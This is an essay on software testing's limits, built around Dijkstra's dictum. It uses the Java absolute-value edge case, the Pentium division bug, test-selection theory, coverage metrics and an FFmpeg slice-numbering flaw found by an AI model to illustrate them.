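# Why software testing shows the presence of bugs but not their absence

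## What Dijkstra said and what a test can show

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Programmers use it to find errors, and most also rely on it when deciding whether a program is fit to release. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) thought it was suited only to finding errors. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." The sentence became one of the best-known remarks in computing, and people still cite it when they argue for mathematical proofs about programs. It is nearly right, and how nearly depends on how many inputs a program can receive and whether the tester may look inside it.

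### A function with one bad input

A single line of code can carry most of the vocabulary. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, used this one as a small example:

`if x < 0 then x := -x`

An absolute value function returns 7 when given either 7 or −7. Suppose its input x is a 32-bit signed integer, the ordinary whole-number type in languages such as Java. The function's specification states what it must do for each permitted input. It might require the function to return, for every x, a number that is zero or greater and equals x or −x. The set of all permitted inputs is the input space, which here holds 2³² numbers, about 4.3 billion, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.

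That range has one more negative number than positive, because zero takes one of the non-negative places, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. Arithmetic in Java wraps round at the limits, and negating −2,147,483,648 gives −2,147,483,648 back. As Pugh (2006) pointed out in *Is Math.abs broken?*, Java's absolute-value routine returns the same negative number, and programmers often use that routine to pick a slot in a table, where slot numbers can't be negative. The Eclipse project had to repair code with this problem. Watson, in *Bug 568416*, explained that the code computed a number from each text string to decide where to store it, and that one string in 2³² leads to the lowest integer. Given such a string, for example "polygenelubricants", the program could fail to store it or to find it again.

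A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program or its design. Paulson (1995) recalled in a message to a mailing list that Dijkstra came to dislike the word "bug" because it makes errors seem less significant. A failure occurs when the program's behaviour breaks its specification. The absolute-value function has a fault from the day somebody writes it, but it fails only when somebody passes it the lowest integer, which may never happen. Whether the function has a fault depends on its specification. If the specification permits only inputs above the lowest integer, the same code is correct, and whoever calls the function must avoid passing it that number.

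A test is a run of the program on a chosen input, together with a verdict on the outcome. The test oracle is whatever supplies the verdict, such as a person with a calculator or a second program. For the absolute value, the oracle can check the result directly against the specification, since it is easy to see whether the result is non-negative and equals x or −x. An oracle that instead compared the result with that of Java's library routine would pass all 4.3 billion inputs, including the bad one, because the library routine returns the same negative number for that input.

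### Refuting and confirming

A program is correct if it produces an acceptable result for every input in its input space D. In symbols, S(x, P(x)) holds for every x in D, where P(x) is the program's result on input x and S(x, y) means that y is an acceptable result for x. A single input for which this condition fails proves the program incorrect. Passing tests on ten thousand different inputs show that the condition holds for those inputs, but not whether it holds for the rest of D.

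Mathematicians accept that one counterexample refutes a conjecture. Dijkstra complained in *Concern for Correctness* that programmers do not apply this standard to their own work. When a program fails, its programmer will plead that it went wrong only in a very special case. Tests can easily miss special cases. A tester who tries 0, 7, −7 and a handful of large numbers on the absolute-value function will see only passes. Even a million inputs, drawn at random with equal chances, have only about one chance in 4,300 of including the one that fails.

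It may seem excessive to demand correctness on every input when a program will only ever meet a few of them. The reply of Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, was that nobody knows in advance which few. A programmer who uses the absolute value of x inside a larger program is reasoning about x in general, and the reasoning is sound only if the function works for whatever x turns out to be. Size makes matters worse. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, then the chance that the whole is correct is something like pᴺ. With p at 0.99 and a thousand components, that comes to about one in 23,000. (The formula assumes that errors in different components are independent, which is a simplification, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.)

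### From Rome to *A Discipline of Programming*

Dijkstra wrote the August 1969 working paper EWD268, number 268 in his private series of manuscripts, for a NATO conference on software engineering. In it, the famous sentence follows his remark that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to show correctness by sampling them. He concluded that a proof of correctness "should depend only upon the program text".

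About sixty people from eleven countries met near Rome at the end of October. According to *Dijkstra's Crisis*, a history of the period, they failed to agree on which techniques the new discipline should consist of. Their exchange on testing, printed in *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), fits that account. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, gave tests a limited role within a proof. They could establish the base cases of an inductive argument, which would then extend the result to all other data. The American Alan Perlis saw no need to prove the algorithm separately. He said that a number of test cases "properly studied will exhaust the testing problem", and that the difficulty is to find the right ones. Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

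Dijkstra's remark doesn't fully answer Perlis, who had claimed that the right tests are enough to show that a program is correct. Perhaps they are, but to know that a set of tests is the right one, you have to argue from how the program works. Dijkstra makes this point in his fuller argument.

That argument is in the *Notes*, whose second edition dates from April 1970. The sentence stands by itself as a corollary to a section on the reliability of mechanisms. The section opens with a hardware multiplier that would need more than 10,000 years to work through all its possible inputs. An engineer who treats the multiplier as a black box, judging it only by inputs and outputs, can test just a sample of cases, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical ones. The engineer therefore has to look inside it, which Dijkstra called "taking the structure of the mechanism into account". People who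 quote only the corollary tend to leave out this part of the argument, though most of the rest of the *Notes* is about how to write programs whose structure a person can reason about.

Inspecting the code doesn't have to take much work, either. Error Prone, a tool that scans Java code for risky patterns without running it, includes a warning about the absolute value of the lowest integer. More black-box testing would be a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. In *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, a talk given after the Rome conference, Dijkstra doubted that automatic test-case generators would help much, since the cases anyone can try remain a negligible fraction of all possible cases.

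Dijkstra changed the wording as he repeated the claim. In that talk, he said testing can show the presence of bugs "very effectively". His Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (Dijkstra, 1972), kept that praise but called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent, where the earlier versions had said "never". *A Discipline of Programming* (Dijkstra, 1976) kept "hopelessly inadequate" but reduced the praise to "quite effective". The later versions are easier to defend because "hopelessly inadequate" is a claim about practice, which can hold despite some exceptions. "Never" is a logical claim, and a program with few enough inputs to test them all is a counterexample.

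By 1972 Dijkstra was also more definite about the remedy. He held that only a convincing proof could significantly raise confidence in a program, and that programmers should develop the program and proof together, because writing the proof afterwards just adds work. He thought that well before the end of the 1970s this approach could make the hardest systems of the day virtually free of bugs, for a few percent of the labour they then required, but this did not happen.

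The 1976 version comes from a chapter on what programs mean, *The characterization of semantics* (1976), in which Dijkstra treats non-deterministic machines, whose starting state does not fully determine what they will do, as the normal case. He had met one in 1958, when he wrote basic software for a computer with interrupts, signals from outside devices that break into a running program at unpredictable moments. A bug in such a program could look just like a passing hardware error, because it might not recur on a second try. The chapter defines the "weakest pre-condition" for a desired result as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the program is certain to reach that result. From any other starting state, a deterministic program will fail, but a non-deterministic one may either fail or pass. Passing a test once therefore does not show that a non-deterministic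 program will always work, even on the input tested.

### Where testing does settle the question

The 32-bit absolute-value function is an exception to Dijkstra's "never". A computer making a hundred million calls a second can test all 2³² inputs in about 43 seconds. If the test checks each output correctly, it either finds an input that gives a wrong result or shows that there is none.

A less obvious exception applies to programs with too many inputs to test them all. If the program is deterministic, the oracle is sound and the environment stays the same, a pass on the input 7 shows that the program is correct on 7 and will remain so. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function on dates. Testing it on all of the roughly seven million dates within 10,000 years of the present shows the absence of bugs for every date that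 people care about.

The condition about the environment matters because a program can be correct on one machine and wrong on another. In the talk after Rome, Dijkstra gave the example of a program that decides whether an integer is even by checking whether its last binary digit is zero. On most machines this works for every integer. But some older machines stored a negative number by flipping every digit of the positive one, which makes the check wrong for every negative number. On those machines −1 ends in a zero, so the program would call it even. Exhaustive testing on the first kind of machine would not have revealed this error.

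Tests can also complete a proof, much as Hoare suggested. The programmer divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each class. Dijkstra had taken a similar approach to an operating system at Eindhoven. In *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968), he made the designer responsible for structuring the system so well that, at each stage, there are few enough relevant test cases to try them all.

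But the proof has to be right. The absolute-value function has two branches, and the argument that one negative and one non-negative test cover everything depends on the premise that negating a negative number always gives a positive one. This is true of the mathematical integers but not of 32-bit integers. Dijkstra knew of this problem, and in the *Notes* he asked programmers to state the properties of machine arithmetic that a proof relies on.

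### The practitioners' objection

Many working programmers find the dictum true but beside the point. A course slide from the University of Washington calls it "accurate, but largely immaterial", because the objective is to build confidence, even in safety-critical applications. Advocates of Extreme Programming, which relies on large sets of automated tests, argue that nothing gives certainty, not even inspection or formal proof. In their view, with some effort, all these techniques can reduce the number of errors to whatever level one wishes. They also ask which word processor one would rather use for six months, one whose makers tested it at length and repaired every error they found, or one that nobody has tested. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, uses a choice between aircraft to question the habit of treating proof as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil.

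This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing is worthless. Dijkstra sometimes came close to that view. In the 1976 chapter he called testing "hardly helpful", and in *Concern for Correctness* he hoped that good structure would eventually reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero. The objection is also fair about proofs, which depend on their assumptions and on a specification that may be wrong. The newsletter essay points out that a little testing may turn up a real bug, while a little work towards a proof often yields nothing usable.

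The weak spot is the phrase "whatever level one wishes". Anyone who wants a particular level of reliability has to be able to tell when the program has reached it, and a set of passed tests is poor evidence about rare failures. A million random tests of the absolute-value function will almost certainly all pass with the fault still in place. The word-processor comparison shows that a tested program is likely to be more reliable than an untested one, which is probably all that the buyer of a word processor needs to know, but it does not estimate how often either will fail.

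One of the speakers in Rome, Peter Lucas, who worked on formal descriptions of programming languages at IBM's laboratory in Vienna, reported such a case. His group's method had exposed an error in how an IBM compiler allocated storage, which both the compiler's writers and the product tests had missed. When another participant asked how often such obscure errors occur in practice, Lucas replied that nobody knows, and "that is just the point". He thought the proof cheaper than the repair, even if only one user ever met the error. He was arguing from cost, as the practitioners did, and the comparison might well come out differently for another program. A third participant, Reynolds, added that an obscure bug becomes more likely to appear as time passes and more people use the program.

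### Programs that keep receiving input

The absolute-value function takes one input, returns one result and stops. In his 1976 chapter, Dijkstra considers only programs like this. He mentions machines that take in a stream of inputs and produce a stream of outputs, but he treats the whole input as part of the starting state to avoid complications.

An agent is a program that repeatedly perceives its surroundings and acts, as a robot's controller does. Its input at any moment is its percept history, which is everything it has perceived so far, in order. The agent function maps every possible percept history to an action, and the agent program is the code or network that produces the actions. An agent is therefore correct only if it acts correctly after every history it could meet, and the number of possible histories grows with each step. A test run of a thousand steps checks the agent's action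 after a thousand histories, but each of these is just the previous one with a single percept added. The tester also has less control over the input, because what the agent perceives next depends partly on what it has just done.

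## Too many inputs to try: the 27-bit multiplier and the Pentium

A program can have too many inputs to try even if it takes only two whole numbers. The multiplier in Dijkstra's *Notes*, part of a computer at his university, multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. One multiplication took "some tens of microseconds". At 20 microseconds each, trying every pair would take about 11,400 years, in line with his figure of more than 10,000.

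Modern hardware can now test every pair of 27-bit factors. At a billion multiplications a second, this takes about 208 days, or about a day if 208 machines share the work. But each extra bit in both factors multiplies the number of pairs by four, so a thousandfold gain in speed allows only five more bits per factor. Today's processors multiply 64-bit integers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs. Testing them all would take about 10²² years at a billion a second, or about ten trillion years with a billion machines.

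Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which consist of a string of significant digits and an exponent. Intel's processors can hold each one in 80 bits. An instruction that takes two such numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, according to Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Division is one such instruction, and Intel's Pentium processor, on sale from 1993, sometimes computed it incorrectly.

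### Five wrong cells

The Pentium's predecessor, the 486, calculated a quotient one binary digit at a time. The Pentium produced two digits per step by a method called SRT after its inventors, Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. SRT resembles long division in base four. At each step the chip picks a quotient digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then replaces the partial remainder p with 4(p − qd), where d is the divisor.

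*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that this works as long as p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. At least one digit will then keep the next p in range, and often two will. The chip can therefore use the first few bits of p and d to look up a suitable digit in a table of 2,048 cells, instead of calculating q exactly.

Five cells held 0 instead of 2. When a division reached one of them, p was just under 8d/3. The chip subtracted nothing, so the next p was about ten times d, too large for the method to recover. The digits already produced were right, so only later digits of the quotient were wrong. In the worst known case, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

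Errors are rarer than the one in every few hundred divisions that five bad cells in 2,048 might suggest. Edelman proved that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and that the divisor must have six consecutive ones in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. Only about one divisor in 200 has the right leading bits, and most dividends cause no trouble even with those divisors.

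The cause of the wrong cells is still disputed. *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a script for loading the table into the chip left out a few entries. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, checked this by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope and reconstructing the table. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. The missing entries fit a single mathematical mistake. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundary lines by one eighth to allow for rounding in the lookup, but they also lowered the top line, which should have stayed where it was. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this mistake from the wrong answers alone. Shirriff thinks Intel's "script" was probably the program that calculated the table.

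Intel fixed the bug by putting a 2 in every unused cell in that part of the table, as Shirriff found from a corrected chip. A mistake about which of those cells a division could reach could no longer cause wrong answers. The new table also needed about a third less circuitry.

### Nicely's primes

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. He used several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. In June one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of his own code and found a real bug in his compiler, which he mistook for the cause. In October a sum from the Pentium differed from the same sum on a 486, and he traced the difference to the reciprocal of one prime, 824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the compiler, the motherboard and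 the data bus, and reproduced the error on a display machine in an office-supply shop. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the chronology.

Nicely noticed the error because he had good test oracles. He calculated the sums by two methods and could compare two models of processor. Most users had neither, and the chip gave no warning when a result was wrong.

Intel's own tests had revealed the fault by about June, and the company was preparing a corrected version, but it had not told its customers. The news spread after Nicely wrote to a dozen people on 30 October. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel offered to replace all the faulty chips. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, had expected the earlier, limited programme to cost less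 than $10 million. In January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million.

### The chance of finding it at random

Suppose that a fraction p of all inputs fail (from here on p is this fraction, and no longer the remainder). A random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

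which is close to np when np is small. Intel put p for the Pentium at about one in 9 billion. A million random divisions then find the fault about 0.01% of the time. If ten thousand teams had each run a million, probably one or so would have seen it. Even odds take about 6.2 billion divisions, and a 95% chance takes 27 billion.

Unsurprisingly, ordinary software tests missed the Pentium bug. The makers of the mathematical program Mathematica ran a huge set of tests on every version, and *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that none had triggered the bug naturally.

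Yet a finished Pentium could do 27 billion divisions in under four hours, going by Pratt's figure of 75 minutes for 9 billion. In November 1994 Andreas Kaiser, who had read about the problem in an internet newsgroup, ran a program that calculated reciprocals of random numbers for a day. According to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, the program got through about 25 billion and found 23 that failed.

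Repairs are cheap only before the chip is made, when engineers have to test it in simulation. Kaivola and colleagues report that, for a later and much more complex Intel processor, the whole chip could be simulated at only two or three clock cycles a second. All the simulation done before manufacture was equivalent to no more than a few minutes of running the real processor. If the Pentium was at all similar, random tests could find the fault easily, but only after Intel had started making the chips.

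Knowledge of the design makes testing much more productive. Coe, a chip designer, wrote Kaiser's failing numbers in binary and worked out from the pattern how the chip must divide. He then predicted that dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 would give a wrong answer. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and confirmed it with the calculator program on a display machine.

A circuit's structure can even make exhaustive testing possible. The Pentium's errors depend only on the significant digits of the two numbers being divided, not their exponents. In single precision, the shortest of the chip's floating-point formats, that leaves 2⁴⁶ pairs to test. At the speed Pratt gives, a hundred Pentiums could divide them all in about four days, and by his count 1,738 of the results would be wrong. But a tester has to look at the circuit to know that the exponents don't matter.

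### One chip, several failure rates

The formula needs a value for p, which depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Intel and IBM were really disagreeing about how to draw them. Intel published its white paper, Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, at the end of November. It treated every bit pattern as equally likely and assumed that a spreadsheet user does a thousand divisions a day. On those assumptions the user would meet an error about once in 27,000 years.

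IBM Research (1994) rejected both assumptions. People calculate with prices and percentages, and simple decimal arithmetic often produces the dangerous patterns. For example, a computer that works out 4.1 − 1.1 gets a number just below 3, whose binary form contains a long run of ones. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk, and that one dividend in 100,000 would then trigger an error, or one failure in 100 million divisions. Assuming 4.2 million divisions a day, IBM calculated that an error would occur every 24 days.

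Gwennap thought IBM's rate was an extreme upper bound and its count of divisions was absurd. When a spreadsheet recalculates, it mostly repeats divisions it has already done, and hardly anyone has 4.2 million different numbers to divide in a day. He also pointed out that IBM sold a competing processor. Nicely sided mostly with Intel because roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing anything. This is good evidence that the errors rarely mattered to anyone, but weaker evidence that they rarely happened, since a user could easily overlook a wrong eighth digit.

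Pratt showed how much the error rate can vary. In one experiment he started from 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. About one division in 4 million went wrong, and some of the errors spread through later calculations. In another he took pairs of whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by the other.

| How the numbers arise | Failures | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
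|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion |
| Simulated spreadsheet arithmetic (IBM Research) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Random arithmetic starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 (Coe's estimate, in Gwennap) | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Whole numbers up to 100, less a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

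The last column comes from the formula and assumes independent tests. The chip is the same in every row. Predicting how often it will fail for a given user requires that user's operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. Nobody had a reliable one for spreadsheets. A tester who only wants to find faults can choose whichever distribution makes failures most common.

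### Choosing better samples

Testers have several ways of doing this. Equivalence partitioning tries one or a few inputs from each class, without first proving that the program treats all inputs in a class alike. Boundary-value testing adds the inputs at and next to the edges of each class, because programmers often get the edges wrong. It catches the absolute-value fault because the lowest integer is an edge of the input space.

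Division is harder to test, because nothing in its specification marks 2.9999995 as an edge. The edges that mattered were in the Pentium's lookup table, and a tester has to know the algorithm to aim at them. The numerical analyst William Kahan wrote a program that tests SRT division at these edges, and Edelman names it as one way to catch the fault directly. But Pratt observed that engineers who believe a table cell is unreachable will not try to write a test for it. He thought random tests had a better chance in such cases, because they do not depend on anyone's beliefs about the design.

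When a program has many separate settings, faults often lie in their combinations. Ten on/off options have 1,024 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that the tests include all four combinations of each pair of options. Four tests (000, 011, 101 and 110) are enough for three options, and six can be enough for ten. But pairwise testing doesn't guarantee finding faults that need three particular settings at once. The four tests above, for example, never switch on all three options. The Pentium's fault appeared only with particular values in ten bits of the divisor and a suitable dividend.

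Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found by simulation that tests chosen from a careful partition of the inputs were often only slightly better at finding failures than the same number of random tests. Random tests can also take much less work to produce, so a tester may be able to run more of them. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and broadly confirmed the result, finding that partitions do much better only when some classes are small and have a high failure rate.

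Suppose the inputs are divided into ten equal classes, and a tenth of the inputs in one class fail. One test per class finds a failure 10% of the time, and ten random tests find one 9.6% of the time. Now suppose one of the ten classes holds only a millionth of all inputs, and all of them fail. One test per class is certain to find the fault, while ten random tests have a one in 100,000 chance. Partitioning is only worth the effort if the tester has some idea where the faults are. It can even make testing less effective. If the failures are thinly spread through one very large class, a single test there is less likely to find one than ten random tests are.

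### Test sets that would prove correctness

Perlis had argued in Rome that the right test cases would be enough. *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) defined two properties that a criterion for choosing them, such as "one negative and one non-negative number", would need. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that meets it fails.

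If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single passing test set that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose the program had a fault. Validity means that some test set meeting the criterion would fail, and reliability means that all of them would then fail, including the one that passed.

For the 32-bit absolute-value function, the criterion "one negative and one non-negative number" is valid because the negative number may be the lowest integer, which exposes the fault. But it isn't reliable, because other choices, such as −7 and 7, pass. The criterion "any one positive number" is reliable but not valid, because every such test passes. Whether a criterion has both properties depends on the program's faults, which the tester is still trying to find.

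For every program, there is a finite test set that the program passes only if it is correct. If the program is correct, any set will do, and if it is faulty, any set containing a failing input will do. However, Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no algorithm can find such a set for every program.

One can see why from a short argument. Take any program M, and write a second program that receives a number x, runs M for x steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let the specification require 0 for every x. The second program always finishes, so anyone can run a finite set of tests on it. If an algorithm could supply a set whose success guaranteed correctness, the tests would reveal whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. (The argument needs x to be unlimited.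 For a pair of 64-bit numbers the whole input space is a finite set that works, but nobody can run it.)

Despite Howden's result, testing can prove particular kinds of program correct. Suppose a tester knows from the code that a function computes some polynomial in x of degree at most d, and that the specification is also such a polynomial. Their difference also has degree at most d, so it is zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. So if the function gives the right answer at d + 1 different points, or four points for a cubic, it is right for every x.

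The tests can be so few mainly because of the assumption about the code, which has to hold exactly. It can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps around. For example, a function that returns 2³¹ times x gives 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, so those two tests can't distinguish it from the constant 0, even though two points normally determine a straight line. The functions differ at x = 1, where the result of the multiplication isn't 0.

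### Intel turns to proof

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace Intel's focus on formal verification of arithmetic to the 1994 Pentium fault. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. *Chips with Confidence* reports that by 1998 engineers had verified the complete floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor. According to Kaivola and Bar Kama's *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (2022), the main method since then has been to simulate the circuit with variables in place of particular numbers, so that one run covers all the variables' possible values.

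For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made formal verification the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, and dropped tests chosen to raise coverage (the share of a design that the tests exercise). The work took about twenty person-years. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any part of the processor. One got through because the formal specification was incomplete, and another because the engineers had not yet verified that piece of logic. The third was an error in the protocol for working with the memory system, which the circuit followed correctly.

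## A faulty line that tests ran millions of times: the FFmpeg decoder

FFmpeg is a free software library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a fault that an attacker might be able to use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. This differs from the Pentium's fault, where random divisions seldom reached the bad table cells.

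### The slice numbered 65535

The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice is a run of macroblocks, which are squares of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from the macroblock next door, but only if both belong to the same slice. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how the check for this goes wrong:

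1. FFmpeg numbers the slices of a frame as it decodes them. The counter is a 32-bit integer, and the program sets no upper limit on it.
2. A table records which slice owns each macroblock position. Its entries have only 16 bits, so they can hold numbers from 0 to 65535.
3. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65535, which is meant to stand for "no slice". The table has one spare entry per row, just outside the picture, and the spare entries keep this value.
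4. For a macroblock at the left edge of the picture, the entry to the left is a spare one. FFmpeg compares it with the current slice number, finds that they differ, and correctly ignores the missing neighbour.
5. A frame with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65535. In that slice the two numbers match, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture and crashes.

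Real video uses a few slices per frame. A frame with 65,536 slices also has to be large, because even with one macroblock per slice, they fill 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

FFmpeg's developers began using 65535 as a marker in 2003, when they added the H.264 decoder. This became a vulnerability only in 2010, when they restructured the surrounding code. Any confidence gained from earlier tests therefore applied to a slightly different program. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical, since they think an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the decoder. The fix, recorded in the code history of FFmpeg (2026), rejects any slice number of 65535 or above.

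Anthropic gave the model FFmpeg's source code and a copy of the program to run, and prompted it to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, identifies a possible fault, and runs the program to check. Coe had worked in the same order on the Pentium. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also turned up other vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in advertising such results, but FFmpeg's developers accepted the repair, so the fault was real.

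Human reviewers missed the mistake for 16 years, although with hindsight it is not hard to see in the source code, where the program compares a number that can exceed 65535 with one that can't.

### Statements, branches and conditions

Testers often measure how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of a program's parts that the tests execute. The choice of which parts to count matters a good deal.

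Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. On the one-line absolute-value function, the input −7 alone achieves 100%, because it runs both the comparison and the negation. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts the outcomes of each decision. Full branch coverage also requires a non-negative input, so that the comparison is false at least once.

Many decisions combine several conditions, which are yes-or-no questions that do not divide into simpler ones. Suppose a decoder used a neighbouring macroblock only when this is true:

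`inside and (same_slice or cross_edges)`

Here `inside` means the neighbour lies inside the picture, and `cross_edges` means the video permits smoothing across slice boundaries. Branch coverage needs only two tests, one for each outcome, and in those tests one of the conditions may not affect the result. The most demanding option is to test every combination of conditions, which takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, or eight in this case.

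Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a compromise between the two, and aviation rules require it for the most critical airliner software. Every condition and the decision as a whole must come out both true and false. For each condition, the tests must also show that it can change the outcome by itself. The usual way to show this is with a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Four tests will do:

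| Test | `inside` | `same_slice` | `cross_edges` | Decoder uses the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | true | false | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | false | false | true | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `same_slice`, tests 2 and 3 only in `cross_edges`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `inside`. If a programmer had left out `inside` by mistake, test 4 would reveal it. With n conditions, MC/DC often needs only n + 1 tests, so ten conditions may take 11 tests instead of 1,024.

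None of this would have exposed the FFmpeg fault. The decoder relied on the 65535 marker to rule out neighbours beyond the edge, so its check was, in simplified form, just

`table[neighbour] == current_slice`

This decision has a single condition, so branch coverage, MC/DC and testing every combination all require the same two tests, one in which the numbers match and one in which they differ. Almost any video with more than one slice provides both.

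The repair adds a check for whether the slice number has reached 65535, and branch coverage now requires a test in which it has. But anyone who writes that check already knows about the problem. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests have run, so it can't show that a check is missing.

### Counting paths

A path is a complete route through a program, including the number of times it repeats each loop. Path coverage would have caught the FFmpeg fault, because a frame with 65,536 slices takes a different path from a frame with fewer, but there are far too many paths to test them all.

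Glenford Myers gave the standard example in his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). A short program has a loop that repeats up to 20 times, and there are five routes through the body of the loop. If the choices are independent, the number of paths is

5 + 5² + … + 5²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴.

At one test a second, this takes nearly four million years. A computer running a million tests a second would need about 3.8 years, and a large company could manage that by dividing the work among many computers. But if the loop may repeat 40 times, the number of tests rises to about 10²⁸, and the same computer would need more than 300 trillion years. The only limit on FFmpeg's loop over slices was the size of the counter.

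Tests can also cover every path through a program and still miss a fault, because a path determines which instructions run but not most of the values they run on. For example, the absolute-value function has two paths, and the inputs −7 and 7 cover both. The lowest integer takes the same path as −7 but gives the wrong answer.

Coverage only measures whether code ran. To expose a fault, a test must run the faulty code while the program is in a state where that code does the wrong thing, and the resulting error must reach something the oracle checks.

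This is why the five million hits are less impressive than they sound. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which line it meant or what it counted as a hit. But a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 8,160 macroblocks. If the line runs once per macroblock, 20 seconds of ordinary video is enough for five million hits, all with very low slice numbers. For this fault, it would have been more useful to count how many different slice numbers the tests had tried.

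### Seeding faults to measure tests

Coverage may still be a good guide on average, even if it fails in a case like this one. To find out, researchers need programs with known faults, and one way to get them is mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different comparison or a missing call. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the suite's score is the share of mutants it kills.

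In the absolute-value function, changing `x < 0` to `x > 0` gives a mutant that turns 7 into −7, so the input 7 kills it. Changing the original condition to `x < -1` gives a mutant that only the input −1 can kill. Changing it to `x <= 0` makes no difference, because the negative of zero is zero. This last mutant is equivalent to the original function, so no test can kill it. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so researchers have to inspect the surviving mutants by hand or make an assumption about them.

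Mutation testing is stricter than coverage because, to kill a mutant, a test must detect the changed line's effect as well as run it. But it doesn't guarantee that the tests will find the actual fault. The inputs −1 and 7 kill every non-equivalent mutant made by swapping the function's comparison, moving its zero by one or dropping its minus sign, but they miss the fault because neither is the lowest integer.

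Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to study five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites by randomly drawing fixed numbers of tests, from 3 to 3,000, out of those each system's developers had written. They measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and coverage of combinations of conditions, and compared these with the share of mutants it killed.

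When suite size was ignored, the rank correlation between coverage and the mutation score was between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a larger suite tends both to cover more code and to kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, typically low to moderate. It dropped to roughly zero for the date library Joda Time, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

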